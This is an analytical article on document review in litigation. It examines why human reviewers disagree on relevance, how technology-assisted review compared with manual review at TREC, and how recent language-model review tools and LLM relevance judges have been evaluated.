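Barnett and Godjevac take the opposite view. They argue that relevance is a matter of degree, so reviewers who must mark each document yes or no have to choose a cutoff. Training is supposed to give everyone the same cutoff, but they think the quality control needed to align the cutoffs perfectly would cost too much. They base this partly on how often the seven teams in their comparison were not unanimous.

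Slips alone could also prevent unanimity. Suppose every email family has a right answer and each team independently gets 11.4% of the families wrong. All seven would then agree on 43% of families, exactly as they did. But slips of this kind would rarely produce a close vote, and close votes were common:

| How the seven teams split | Observed | If all disagreement came from independent slips |
|---|---|---|
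| 7 to 0 | 43% | 43% |
| 6 to 1 | 20% | 39% |
| 5 to 2 | 17% | 15% |
| 4 to 3 | 19% | 4% |

The teams split four to three on 2,295 families, about five times as many as in the hypothetical case. Disagreement was therefore concentrated on particular families, as Barnett and Godjevac would expect if some documents lie near the line. But some of those families may have had clear answers that were hard to find, for example in a long attachment. We can't tell from the votes alone whether a document was borderline or difficult to review.

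Nelson (2011), a lawyer at the firm Cleary Gottlieb, makes a similar case from experience in *The False Dichotomy of Relevance*. Nelson cites a request from the Federal Trade Commission, an antitrust regulator, for all documents about a company's plans relating to any relevant product, and imagines an employee's calendar entry for a product development meeting that gives only the product's name and a date. The entry may or may not be responsive to the request, and adding a list of attendees or an agenda might change the answer. Nelson has also watched capable experts train software side by side and reach quite different interpretations of relevance.

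Nelson believes that a large proportion of documents in most lawsuits fall into this gray area, but doesn't count them. Nelson proposes asking whether the party receiving the documents would reasonably find a missing one interesting, and judging a review only by its clear misses. This assumes that people can agree on what a clear miss is, so Nelson differs from Grossman and Cormack mainly over how many documents fall in the gray area.

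Lawyers can also have good reasons to set different thresholds. According to the TREC Legal Track's description of the role, a Topic Authority should weigh "pragmatic considerations of legal strategy and tactics" as well as the subject matter. The same lawyer might therefore accept borderline documents when the opponent is likely to challenge every omission, and reject them when both sides want a small production. Having a single Topic Authority for each request makes scoring possible by choosing one of several reasonable thresholds.

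Webber, Chandar and Carterette studied which kinds of documents people disagree on. They used two older TREC collections in which several people had judged the same documents, and combined the rankings of many search systems into one score for each document. In one collection, if the first assessor had marked a highly ranked document relevant, a second assessor almost always agreed. If such a document had a low rank, the second assessor was about as likely to reject it as to accept it. When the first assessor had marked a document irrelevant, the second was more likely to disagree if the systems had ranked it highly. The strength of the relationship varied greatly by topic.

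In *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track*, a post on his blog e-Discovery Team, Losey contrasts this paper with Grossman and Cormack's and reads it as suggesting that relevance is inherently fuzzy. But simple mistakes would produce the same pattern. Suppose two reviewers each accept 80% of relevant documents and 2% of irrelevant ones, and their mistakes are independent. If half of the highly ranked documents are relevant, the second reviewer will accept 78% of those the first accepted. If only 1% of the low-ranked documents are relevant, the figure falls to 24%, because most of the low-ranked documents the first reviewer accepted are irrelevant.

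Webber, Chandar and Carterette write that nobody knows how much disagreement comes from inattention, how much from different ideas of relevance and how much from different thresholds. Losey blames both human error and the vagueness of the concept of relevance. When he repeated his search, he changed his mind mainly about borderline documents, which fits vagueness better than error.

### Separating threshold from inconsistency

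The number of documents each team marked gives some information about the cause, even without an answer key. If one team marks more documents than another, the two must disagree at least as often as the gap between their totals:

disagreements = marked only by X + marked only by Y

forced by the gap = total for X − total for Y, where X marked more

remaining disagreements = 2 × marked only by Y

Among the seven teams, Team B marked 6,570 families responsive and Team D marked 2,799. They disagreed on 4,181 families, of which Team B marked 3,976 and Team D marked 205. Given their totals, the two teams had to disagree on at least 6,570 − 2,799 = 3,771 families, or 90% of the disagreements. The other 410 are the 205 families that only Team D marked and an equal number that only Team B marked.

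In the Verizon study, the two new teams marked 1,438 and 1,209 documents and disagreed about 1,487. The difference between their totals accounts for only 229 of those disagreements, or 15%. The other 1,258 arose because each team marked documents that the other rejected.

Random marking would also produce some one-sided disagreement between teams with very different totals. It therefore helps to compare the number marked only by the stricter team with the number expected if both teams had kept their totals but chosen at random:

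| Teams | Raw agreement | Disagreements | Share forced by the gap | Marked only by the stricter team | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-team comparison, B and D | 66% | 4,181 | 90% | 205 | 1,283 |
| Seven-team comparison, B and E | 72% | 3,402 | 96% | 60 | 1,507 |
| Seven-team comparison, C and G | 74% | 3,141 | 10% | 1,408 | 2,707 |
| Verizon, new Teams A and B | 70% | 1,487 | 15% | 629 | 861 |

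Teams B and E had almost the same raw agreement as the two Verizon teams. But Team B accepted 98% of the families that Team E marked relevant, so the two could have been judging relevance in nearly the same way with different thresholds. The stricter Verizon team, by contrast, marked 629 documents relevant that the other team rejected, not far below the 861 expected by chance. Teams C and G were in the same comparison as B and E and had the same training, but their disagreement was also mostly two-sided, with each team accepting families that the other rejected.

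More than one cause can produce the pattern that the calculation identifies. Team B might have thought that the request covered an additional subject, which would make its disagreement with Team E one-sided but a matter of interpretation. Error could also produce the pattern, since a team that skipped attachments would mark fewer documents than one that opened them. To find out, someone would have to read a sample of the families that only Team B marked. If most were weaker examples of what both teams accepted, a different threshold would be the likely cause.

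Two-sided disagreement between teams can also come from differences in threshold between individuals. Each Verizon team divided its documents among five reviewers. If a strict reviewer on one team and a generous one on the other read the same document, and the roles were reversed for the next document, the teams would disagree in both directions even if all ten people ranked the documents in the same order of relevance. The calculation is therefore more informative for two individuals, such as a pair of players in the T's game, than for two teams.

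The Verizon litigator's rulings add a little information. He accepted about a quarter of the documents that only Team A had marked responsive, and about the same share of those that only Team B had marked. By his standard, each team had mostly added documents that should have been left out, not responsive ones that the other team had missed.

The two patterns need different remedies. For Teams B and E, the client would have to set the threshold and show the teams examples from both sides of it. Asking them to read more carefully would probably change little. For the Verizon teams, a common threshold might have removed only a small part of the disagreement. Their managers could have asked the same reviewers to mark a sample again without seeing their earlier answers. Reviewers who often contradicted themselves would need more time or a second reader to catch their mistakes, while those who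 gave the same answers again and could explain them would need a ruling on what the request meant.

In 2011 the TREC organizers resolved disagreements without needing to know their cause. According to Losey, two reviewers independently marked most of the sampled documents, and the Topic Authority settled the cases where they differed. The second reading catches many slips, and the Topic Authority's ruling applies one interpretation and one threshold to the disputed documents. The procedure doesn't correct a mistake that both reviewers make.

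Developers who use people to check AI outputs can do the same calculation. Suppose two people decide whether each of 1,000 outputs breaks a safety rule and disagree about 300. If one flags 400 outputs and the other flags only 100 of those 400, the developer needs to decide how serious a breach has to be before it counts. If both flag 250 but have only 100 in common, moving the cutoff won't help much, and the developer should find out whether the reviewers are missing things or reading the rule differently.

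## Did technology-assisted review do better than human reviewers?

The Verizon study could not show whether software was more accurate than people, because it did not score the two systems against the litigator's answers. The 2009 TREC exercise allowed a more direct test, because senior lawyers had ruled on thousands of disputed documents. In a 2011 article, Grossman and Cormack used the corrected answers to score the first-pass reviewers and two of the competing teams, one from the University of Waterloo in Canada and one from the search company H5. They conclude that technology-assisted review "can (and does) yield more accurate results" than having people read everything, with much less work.

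### How the two teams worked

Waterloo took on four requests. Its people began with a search engine, looking for as many different kinds of relevant document as they could find. They marked about 12,500 documents in 76 hours, or one every 22 seconds, and used the markings to train a program originally meant for filtering spam. Cormack and Mojdeh, in *Machine Learning for Information Retrieval*, explain how it works. The program breaks each document into overlapping strings of four characters and gives each string a weight. A document's score, s, is the sum of the weights of the strings it contains, and its estimated probability of being relevant is

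p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The program learns most from the documents it misjudges. When a person marks a document relevant, the program adds 1 − p to the weight of each string in it, where p is the probability of relevance the program had given the document. When a person marks it irrelevant, the program subtracts p. Each string in a relevant document therefore gains 0.5 if the program had given the document a probability of 50%, but only 0.1 if it had given 90%.

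In the next phase, called active learning, the program ranked the whole collection and people read the highest-ranked documents they had not yet seen, pressing one key for relevant and another for irrelevant. They reviewed about 50,000 documents, spending roughly three seconds on each. The team retrained the program on the new markings from time to time. People also rechecked documents where their marking conflicted with the program's score.

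The team decided when to stop by estimating how many relevant documents were left. The scores of the relevant documents it had found roughly followed a bell curve with its lower end missing, because nobody had read that far down the ranking. The team fitted a complete curve to these scores to estimate the total. For the request about prepay transactions, the estimate was 1,919, the team marked 2,154 documents relevant, and the later official figure was 2,454. The method can't count relevant documents that look nothing like those already found.

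The Waterloo team had planned to submit some high-scoring documents unread, but the estimates suggested that this would lower precision more than it raised recall. Cormack and Mojdeh write that people therefore read every document the team submitted. Their results table suggests an exception on the football request, where people marked 7,365 documents relevant and "ad hoc rules" for web addresses apparently added the other 15,900 or so. On the other three requests, a person had approved every submitted document.

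H5 took on one request, about destroying or keeping documents, and used a different method. Its staff first defined relevance in more detail than an ordinary review manual does. They then wrote many narrow queries, partly with automatic help. Each query might match only a few documents, nearly all of them relevant, but together the queries were meant to find most of the relevant documents in the collection. The staff measured recall and precision on samples, corrected the queries and repeated the process, reading 20,000 documents along the way. H5 declined to say how many hours this took.

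Waterloo spent about 118 hours on its four requests, or 30 hours each. TREC's volunteers had reviewed 25 documents an hour in 2006. At that rate, reading all 836,165 documents for a single request would take more than 33,000 hours. Grossman and Cormack were therefore comparing a small amount of software-guided reading with far more reading done without software.

### The results for each request

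Nobody had read the whole collection. The first-pass reviewers had marked a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request, and Grossman and Cormack used these samples to estimate how well the reviewers would have done on all the documents. Law students reviewed documents for the first two requests in the table, and lawyers working for professional review companies reviewed them for the other three.

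| Request | Recall: team / reviewers | Precision: team / reviewers | F1: team / reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 78% / 76% | 91% / 5% | 84% / 10% |
| Compliance with an accounting standard | 67% / 80% | 88% / 27% | 76% / 40% |
| Financial forecasts | 87% / 25% | 69% / 13% | 77% / 17% |
| Destroying or keeping documents (H5) | 76% / 37% | 84% / 26% | 80% / 30% |
| Football and gambling on it | 76% / 79% | 91% / 89% | 83% / 84% |
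| Average | 77% / 59% | 85% / 32% | 80% / 36% |

The average differences in precision and F1 are much too large to be due to chance. The difference in average recall is not statistically significant. It comes entirely from the requests about forecasts and about destroying documents, where the professional reviewers found 25% and 37% of the relevant documents. The law students found about as many relevant documents as Waterloo did on one request and apparently more on the other. On the football request, none of the three measures differed significantly.

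The students' precision on prepay transactions was 5%, more because relevant documents were rare than because the students were extremely careless. Only about 0.3% of the collection was relevant, so wrongly marking about 4% of the other documents as relevant was enough to bring precision that low.

Keeling and colleagues object that volunteer law students are a poor substitute for practicing attorneys, but the table gives little support for this. The students' average F1 was about 25%, and the professionals averaged 23% on their two requests other than the football one. The two groups worked on different requests, so these averages don't show that they were equally good, but it isn't clear that replacing the students with professionals would have changed the result.

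### Why reviewers missed documents

Grossman and Cormack also read 211 documents that professional reviewers had rejected but that both the competing team and the Topic Authority had accepted. They sorted the reviewers' mistakes into three groups:

| | Destroying documents | Football | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error | 98 | 39 | 137 |
| Misread or ignored the guidelines | 56 | 11 | 67 |
| Arguable even under the guidelines | 6 | 1 | 7 |

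The article reports totals of 65%, 31% and 4%, although the counts work out to 65%, 32% and 3%. One of the 67 documents is an automatic warning that a mailbox was nearly full, which asked the user to delete old items. The Topic Authority had decided that such warnings were about destroying documents. Another is an email from someone who had to leave work early for a stepson's football game. A reviewer who had only the request could reasonably have rejected either document.

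About a third of these misses were therefore failures to apply the senior lawyer's definition, and knowing that definition better might have prevented them. The sample can't show how common each kind of mistake was overall, because it includes only misses that a team noticed and a Topic Authority confirmed. Grossman and Cormack were also judging their own earlier work, since Grossman had made the rulings on document destruction and Cormack had run Waterloo's football entry.

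They also had a role in the main comparison, since each of the five requests involved either a Waterloo submission or Grossman's own rulings. They disclose their roles, and most of the data are available to other researchers, but they had an interest in the result.

### Two teams out of eleven

Grossman and Cormack chose H5 and Waterloo because they expected these teams to make the strongest case for technology-assisted review, and they already knew that the two had the best scores on their requests. To allow for this, they multiplied their p-values by 11, the number of teams, and the precision and F1 results remained highly significant. The results are therefore unlikely to come from picking a lucky team, but these two teams were unusually good and don't represent the rest.

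Keeling and colleagues average all 24 submissions from the exercise and get 41% recall and 51% precision. The human reviewers had 59% recall and 32% precision, so by this comparison they found more of the relevant documents. The average isn't quite fair to the teams, because it includes two requests for which Grossman and Cormack gave no reviewer scores. One of them is the request about financial analysts, whose official scores the organizers considered unreliable.

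A fairer comparison uses only the five requests in the table. Other teams made 12 submissions on those requests. Judging by the published figures, six had a higher F1 than the reviewers and six had a lower one. Only one of the 12 had higher recall, so most teams with software would have handed over fewer of the relevant documents than the reviewers would have, though usually with fewer irrelevant ones mixed in. The results therefore support Grossman and Cormack's claim that technology-assisted review can do better, but they give a lawyer little reason to expect that any particular system will.

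Keeling and colleagues consider it a bigger problem that people on the winning teams removed the software's mistakes, so nobody can tell how much of the precision came from the algorithm. This is a good objection to using the study to justify producing documents unread, but a weaker one to the article itself, which defines technology-assisted review as a combination of people and software and warns against using the technology without human judgment.

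### Access to the judge

The teams could consult the Topic Authority and appeal, while the reviewers could not defend their markings. Grossman and Cormack argue, however, that the teams were at a disadvantage in one respect because they had less written guidance. On the accounting request, for example, the teams had to find out which transactions and companies were involved, while the reviewers received a list.

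In a 2017 paper, Cormack and Grossman report that on four requests, appeals raised the best submission's estimated recall from below 20% in the organizers' draft report to about 80% in the final one. They argue that ordinary mistakes could explain such a jump without any favoritism toward the systems. If 0.3% of documents are relevant, and reviewers mark 75% of those and 1% of the others as relevant, a system with a true recall of 80% will seem to have a recall of only about 15% until someone corrects the reviewers' mistakes.

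But the final scores depend heavily on which mistakes the teams reported. Keeling and colleagues note that teams appealed 32% of their disagreements with the reviewers on average. One of the two chosen teams appealed more than half, and the other appealed 97.5%. These two teams therefore got more of the markings against them corrected than most competitors did. Grossman and Cormack reply that they know of few reviewer mistakes that the teams overlooked, and that those mistakes made the reviewers look better than they were.

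Extrapolation from the sample magnified the effect of each ruling. According to an analysis by Webber, cited by Keeling and colleagues, a document that no team had submitted could count up to 150 times as much as others. If the Topic Authority rejected one such document after a reviewer had accepted it, the reviewers' estimated precision fell and the teams' recall rose. Webber found that the law students' precision on one request would be 41% without the extrapolation, rather than 5%.

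The 41% figure doesn't answer Grossman and Cormack's question, because the sample had a far higher proportion of relevant documents than the whole collection. Estimating what would happen if reviewers read everything requires extrapolation. But the result depends on the Topic Authorities' rulings on a fairly small number of heavily weighted documents, and they knew that a team had challenged each one.

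### How good were the best reviewers?

Webber's analysis comes from a workshop paper, "Re-examining the Effectiveness of Manual Review" (2011), which he says was inspired by Grossman and Cormack's article (post quoted in Durusau, 2011, *How accurate can manual review be?*). Their article treats the reviewers of each request as a group, while Webber compared individual reviewers. He found large differences among them and concluded that the review had lacked the direction and quality control of a real professional project.

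He then recalculated the scores without the reviewers who had accepted an unusually large or small share of their documents, in effect giving their work to the more typical reviewers. According to Keeling and colleagues, this generally improved the reviewers' results on every request but one, apparently football, where the reviewers had already matched Waterloo. On some requests, individual reviewers had higher recall and precision than the best system.

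Losey, the lawyer who had tested his own consistency, took this as evidence that good reviewers can beat software. Roitblat disagreed in OrcaTec's *On Some Selected Search Secrets* (2012). He pointed out that the reviewers' first markings were the answer key, so each reviewer started with a perfect score and lost points only when a team won an appeal, which changed the key afterward. If no team appealed any markings in a reviewer's batch, that reviewer scored 100% on both measures.

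Roitblat also objected that most reviewers had marked only one batch of about 500 documents, so the best might have been lucky or had an easy batch. On the request about destroying documents, TREC's final answers included 224 relevant documents in a sample of 7,129, or about 16 in each batch. With so few, a reviewer who would find 37% of relevant documents in the long run could easily find from 15% to 60% of them in a single batch. Among a dozen or more reviewers, a few would probably look excellent by chance, and comparing the best of them with a system's average over the whole sample favors the reviewers.

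Chance does not explain the worst reviewers well, such as the one on the prepay request whose batch the organizers left out of the final scores. Webber also excluded reviewers based on how many documents they accepted, not how accurate they were, so he did not simply remove the low scorers. A better-managed review could plausibly have done better. But nobody had a second batch from the same reviewers, which could have shown whether the top scorers were more skilled rather than lucky.

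Roitblat sold predictive coding, but he argued that the experiment could not show whether people or software were better, because its designers had built it to compare systems with one another.

### Keeling and colleagues' own test

Keeling and colleagues argue that lawyers should keep using the software, but that people should read the documents it selects. They tested this on a real case with more than ten million documents. They set their model's cutoff to give 75% recall, and its precision at that cutoff was 80.7%. First-level reviewers then read the documents above the cutoff, following a protocol written by experts on the subject.

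In a random sample of 1,602 of these documents, the reviewers had accepted 1,384 and rejected 218. Experts read the 218 without knowing the earlier decisions and judged 57 of them responsive. Keeling and colleagues report that the whole process achieved 96.4% precision and present this as a major gain from human review.

That figure isn't precision. It is the share of the 1,602 documents that the reviewers had not wrongly rejected:

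1 − 57 / 1,602 = 96.4%

The reviewers' precision depends on how many of the 1,384 documents they accepted were really responsive, and the experts did not read those documents. The model's precision of 80.7% allows a rough estimate. At that rate, about 1,293 of the 1,602 documents in the sample would have been responsive. The reviewers rejected 57 of these, so about 1,236 of the 1,384 they accepted would have been responsive, a precision of about 89%.

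The reviewers therefore probably improved the production by removing about half of the irrelevant documents. They also lowered recall from 75% to about 72%, slightly below the 75% to 80% that Keeling and colleagues call typical for a legal production. A client who fears revealing confidential material might accept that loss, but the opposing party might not.

Keeling and colleagues also argue that software can't reliably find the most important documents in a case. Of 1,015 documents later used as exhibits, mostly in depositions, the model had scored 425 below 90 out of 100. But the lawyers had trained the model to recognize responsive documents, and a clearly responsive document can still be unimportant. Keeling and colleagues didn't test whether first-level reviewers could have picked out the future exhibits.

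### One archivist and 401,960 emails

The TREC comparison was between people using software and a different group working without it. For the 2017 paper, subtitled "Roger and Me", Cormack and Grossman removed the difference between reviewers by using the same person's judgments in both conditions. Roger Christman, the Virginia archivist, had already classified 401,960 emails from the governor's office by reading them. The researchers simulated what would have happened if software had chosen which emails he read. Whenever their program selected an email, they gave the program Christman's original decision.

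The program kept learning and selecting until it estimated that few relevant emails were left. Where it disagreed with Christman's first decision, the researchers used a second decision that he had made more than two years later. To score the results, they accepted the answer when his first two decisions agreed and used a third when they did not. He made three kinds of decision:

| Decision | Share he first marked | Recall: reading everything / assisted | Precision: reading everything / assisted | Readings: reading everything / assisted |
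|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject to a legal hold | 5% | 97% / 96% | 91% / 96% | 401,960 / 40,522 |
| Public record | 38% | 89% / 90% | 84% / 89% | 381,819 / 332,410 |
| Restricted record | 18% | 98% / 95% | 75% / 80% | 146,594 / 38,048 |

Average F1 rose only from 88% to 91%, but the number of readings fell by more than half. Readings fell by 90% for the legal hold and only 13% for public records. The program can save little work when relevant documents are common, because someone still has to read them.

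Even the small gain in accuracy may not have come from the software's classifications. The assisted method used Christman's second decisions on the disputed emails, while the method of reading everything used only his first. His second decisions also helped determine the answer key, which probably favored the assisted method.

The paper's other experiment separates the two effects. It uses 49 older TREC topics, 567,528 documents and the judgments of two assessors, scored against those of a third:

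| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 | Average readings per topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads everything | 57% | 69% | 63% | 567,528 |
| One person reads what the software selects | 55% | 81% | 62% | 22,911 |
| The same, with a second person settling disputes | 64% | 82% | 69% | 23,662 |

Software alone barely changed F1 but cut the reading by 96%. F1 improved when a second person settled the cases where the first person and the software disagreed, which took only about 750 more readings per topic. Without the software, finding the first person's mistakes would have required a second reading of far more documents.

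Both experiments are simulations. Christman made his first decisions without the program's ranking, and people may judge an email differently after reading fifty similar ones. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that nobody had studied how such a ranking affects the reader. The simulation also assumes that Christman would have been no more tired after 400,000 emails than after 40,000, which probably biases the comparison in favor of reading everything.

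### Where the advantage came from

Choosing which documents people read can explain much of Waterloo's precision. On the prepay request, the team marked 35% of the 6,145 documents it read as relevant, compared with a prevalence of about 0.3% in the whole collection. Suppose that the law students, with their estimated error rates, had read a set in which 35% of documents were relevant:

relevant documents accepted = 0.756 × 35% = 26.5%

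irrelevant documents accepted = 0.042 × 65% = 2.7%

precision = 26.5 / (26.5 + 2.7) = 91%

Waterloo's precision was also 91%. The students would probably have made more mistakes on Waterloo's documents, because the irrelevant documents that a search or ranking selects tend to look relevant. Still, the calculation shows that a team can go from 5% precision to about 90% without reading any more carefully.

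No particular algorithm seems to have been necessary. H5 did about as well with hand-built queries as Waterloo did with a program that learned from examples. People may not need to guide the search either. *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) reports that fully automatic selection scored 0.71 at TREC in 2016, while two efforts in which people helped choose the documents scored 0.67 and 0.51. These are only three entries, and none of them competed against people reading every document.

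Selection can't explain why the professional reviewers missed most of the relevant documents about forecasts and destroying records, because they were given those documents and rejected them. A consistent interpretation of the request probably mattered more. A small team can settle a question once and apply the answer to every similar document, and its software will show those documents together. The reviewers did as well as Waterloo on football, where most readers already knew what the subject was.

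Waterloo's predictions complicate this explanation. Cormack and Mojdeh did not think they understood the request about financial forecasts well, and they predicted a recall of 50% and a precision of 30%. The official scores, counting each document separately, were 86% and 61%. They may have understood the request better than they believed, or their appeals may have persuaded the Topic Authority to accept their interpretation.

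Access to the Topic Authority was not enough for a team to do well, because all eleven teams had the same right to consult and appeal, and most had lower recall than the reviewers. It may still have been essential to H5 and Waterloo, the two that did well, but the published scores don't show how they would have done without it.

The software most likely saved nearly all of the labor and produced much of the gain in precision. Most of the gain in recall probably came from a shared understanding of the request, formed partly in conversation with the Topic Authority, who had the final say on relevance. To test this, researchers could have had Waterloo's own readers mark a random sample without software and then asked the Topic Authority for blind rulings on the same documents. An AI developer can run the same kind of test before concluding that an assistant makes raters more accurate. The same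 raters would judge comparable outputs with and without the assistant, with the same access to the policy's author in both cases.

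## Can language models replace human reviewers as judges of relevance?

The software in those comparisons learned from documents that people had marked for the same request. A language model can review documents without such examples because it can follow written instructions. A law firm can give it much the same guidance that contract reviewers get and ask it for a decision on every document.

### From a review protocol to a label

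Omrani, Yang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Bar* (2024), describe a prototype from the legal software company Relativity. It starts from the review protocol, the instructions that senior attorneys write for a review team. The developers copy the parts about responsiveness, the people and terms involved and the issues in the case into a prompt. They leave out the parts about privilege and personal data, which could harm the model's answers. The system then repeats these steps for each document:

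1. It sends the prompt and the text of the document to the language model.
2. The model quotes passages that suggest the document is responsive.
3. The model writes reasons for and against.
4. The model gives a score, from 1 for not responsive to 4 for very responsive.

A cutoff turns the score into a yes or no. In this test, a score of 2, "borderline", counted as yes.

Lawyers change how an older classifier decides by marking more documents, but they can change how a prompted model decides by rewriting its instructions. This saves them from marking training documents and from arguing with the other side over whether to disclose the nonresponsive ones. But the prototype receives only the prompt and one document at a time, so it can miss whatever depends on an earlier email. It also can't ask a supervisor what an unclear instruction means. Grossman, Cormack and Baron add in *Does the LLMperor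 Have New Clothes?* (National Law Review, 2024) that slightly different prompts can produce very different answers.

### A key made with the model's answers in view

Omrani and colleagues, who all worked for Relativity or Redgrave Data, tested the prototype in a live US lawsuit in which contract attorneys had already marked about 118,500 documents. The researchers used two OpenAI models that are now long out of date. Senior attorneys marked a sample of 547 documents to provide the gold standard, and they could see both the contract attorneys' decisions and GPT-4's output.

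| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract attorneys | 55% | 91% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 60% | 74% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89% | 61% | 72% |

The published counts imply that about 45% of the documents were responsive and that GPT-4 marked 72% responsive. Marking every document responsive would have given an F1 of 62%, so GPT-4's F1 of 74% is less impressive than it looks.

The result also depends heavily on 90 sampled documents that the contract attorneys had rejected and GPT-4 had accepted. The senior attorneys judged 38 of them responsive. Those 38 represent about 23,000 documents in the collection, or 44% of the estimated responsive total. If the senior attorneys had judged only 19 responsive, the contract attorneys' F1 would have been 79% and GPT-4's 63%.

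GPT-4's reasons, like the written arguments in the TREC appeals, may have corrected the senior attorneys or only persuaded them. The study can't show which, because nobody ruled on the same documents blind. Omrani and colleagues reply that senior attorneys normally see earlier decisions when they settle disputes. That is a good way to run a case, but it makes the answer key less independent of the system it is used to test.

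A test by another company, HaystackID, had a different weakness. *GenAI Document Review Case Study* (2025) used the original human review as the answer key and did not account for errors in it. If a reviewer had overlooked a responsive document and the model found it, the test counted the model's correct answer as a mistake.

### A blind key and a disputed comparison

In the law firm Redgrave's 2026 test on the opioid documents, the expert marked the sample before seeing any of the model's answers. The task was also harder than sorting by topic, because a document was responsive only if it bore on whether someone had complied with, broken or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances.

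Redgrave compared Relativity's commercial product, aiR for Review, with a team of 24 people who read documents in an order chosen by older software. Robert Keeling, who had defended human review in 2020, led the study. In *Results Are In*, a post on Relativity's website, Keeling reports that aiR required about 18 hours of attorney time, while the team needed 1,123 hours.

| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
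|---|---|---|---|
| aiR | 88% | 29% | 43% |
| Older software and 24 reviewers | 64% | 39% | 49% |

Keeling emphasizes recall, and aiR's recall was much higher than the team's. But aiR also marked about 224 of the 1,000 sampled documents responsive, compared with about 120 for the team, and its F1 score was lower.

Cormack and Grossman object that the two processes were doing different jobs. The older software's selections counted only if a reviewer also accepted them, while aiR's selections counted without any human check. When they applied the same rule to both, aiR's advantage in recall disappeared:

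| | Recall, software alone | Recall, after reviewers' rejections |
|---|---|---|
| aiR | 88% | 59.5% |
| Older software | 97% | 64% |

The older software had therefore found almost everything the expert wanted, but the reviewers then rejected about a third of it. Cameron points out that the team's routine quality check missed these rejections and put recall at 100%.

The 97% figure is not strong evidence for the older software, though, because the software had selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, or 76%. Handing over all the selected documents would have meant a precision of about 9%.

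Cormack and Grossman make a better case with S-CAL, a classifier they designed. They trained it on 2,000 of the contract reviewers' markings and used it to classify the remaining documents. Its overlap with the expert was 36%, compared with 32% for the reviewers whose markings trained it, perhaps because it averaged out some of their scattered mistakes. The overlap for aiR was 28% with the lenient cutoff that produced 88% recall, and 42% with a stricter one. The expert had marked only 73 documents responsive, so these differences are uncertain, but the results don't show a clear advantage for the language model over a much simpler program.

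The results also don't show whether aiR or S-CAL was cheaper. At the team's pace, marking 2,000 documents for S-CAL would have taken very roughly 50 to 65 hours. That is more than aiR's 18 hours, but the work would have been paid at contract reviewers' rates. S-CAL then runs in seconds on ordinary hardware, once the documents have been converted to numbers. Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman what it charges for using aiR beyond the allowance in a subscription.

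After the blind review, Redgrave showed the expert aiR's reasons for 151 documents that he had rejected and aiR had accepted. The expert changed ten to responsive and, according to Cameron, six more to borderline. Accepting all ten changes would raise aiR's precision from 29% to 33% and barely affect its recall. Keeling presents the changed documents as responsive ones that the expert had missed. Cameron replies that no second expert checked whether aiR's reasons were correct or only persuasive, and that nobody used aiR's reasons to challenge the expert's decisions to accept documents. The second review could therefore only bring him closer to aiR.

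Classifiers trained on examples have beaten prompted language models on another legal task. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) describes a test on implicit legal citations in French court decisions, with 1,015 items. On a correlation measure where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, a combination of trained classifiers scored 0.53, while the best of ten prompted models scored 0.31. Four of the ten answered yes at least 94% of the time. Those four had F1 scores of 61% to 63%, but none had a correlation score above 0.17. The prompted models were fairly small and had freely available weights, so the strongest current models might do better.

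### Privilege and price

Mistakes about privilege are more dangerous, because a document handed over in error can reveal a client's confidential advice. Most recent research compares language models with other software rather than with lawyers. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) studies a related government privilege, which protects internal deliberations. Agencies often can't send unreleased records to an outside company, so the researchers used a small model that runs on consumer hardware. With step-by-step reasoning and examples based on earlier errors, it beat previous classifiers on recall and on F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight.

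ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy* reports on a June 2026 test by the vendor DecoverAI, in which nine models classified 100 documents, 27 of them responsive. The model with the highest F1, 87%, cost about two cents a document. The most expensive model cost eight cents and scored 76%, while one that cost about a quarter of a cent scored 82%. The test was small and run only once, so a handful of borderline decisions could change the ranking. DecoverAI also did not publish its labeling method, and it sells the system in which all nine models ran.

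A more accurate model doesn't always reduce the total bill. If people read everything the software selects, then

share of the collection to read = prevalence × recall / precision

Suppose 3% of a million documents are responsive, and an older classifier has 90% recall and 10% precision. People would then have to read 27% of the collection. A language model with the same recall and 30% precision would cut that to 9%, or 180,000 fewer documents. eDiscovery Today's *More Accurate (Gen)AI Doesn’t Always Reduce Total Document Review Costs* (2026) summarizes an analysis in which Jeremy Pickens, of the legal services company Elevate, assumes a fee of ten cents a document for language models and none for older classifiers. At that fee, running the model on the whole collection would cost $100,000, so it would save money only if human review cost more than 56 cents a document. If only 1% of the documents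 were responsive, human review would have to cost more than $1.67 a document. If the model's fee were a quarter of a cent a document, it would hardly matter.

Courts may not ask for much evidence. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the court in *Schulte* described aiR as "a form of technology-assisted review". The decision also indicates that a party need not disclose detailed performance figures unless its opponent shows a specific deficiency. The opponent may then be unable to find out whether the answer key behind a claimed recall was blind.

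### UMBRELA and the ranking of search systems

Search researchers also disagree about whether models can replace the assessors who create answer keys. Since late 2022, Microsoft has used language models alongside people to judge Bing search results. *UMBRELA* (2024) introduces an open-source version of the method. Its prompt contains instructions to consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well a passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is, and then to score it from 0 to 3.

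Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, tried UMBRELA at TREC, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. Nineteen teams had submitted 77 sets of search results, called runs. Human assessors judged passages for 27 topics without any help from the model, and UMBRELA judged the same passages. The researchers then ranked the runs by each set of judgments and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

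tau = (pairs of runs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau was 0.89 for a score that covers the first 20 results and gives more credit for relevant passages near the top. The 77 runs form 2,926 pairs, so roughly 160 of them, or 5.5%, were in opposite order in the two rankings. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that UMBRELA can replace human judgments for comparing systems in this kind of evaluation. Having people correct or filter its work brought no clear benefit.

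Rankings for single topics agreed much less, with an average tau of 0.55, so about 22% of pairs were in the opposite order. Averaging over topics removes much of this disagreement, but the results for single topics are more relevant to document review because a lawyer usually has one case and a few requests.

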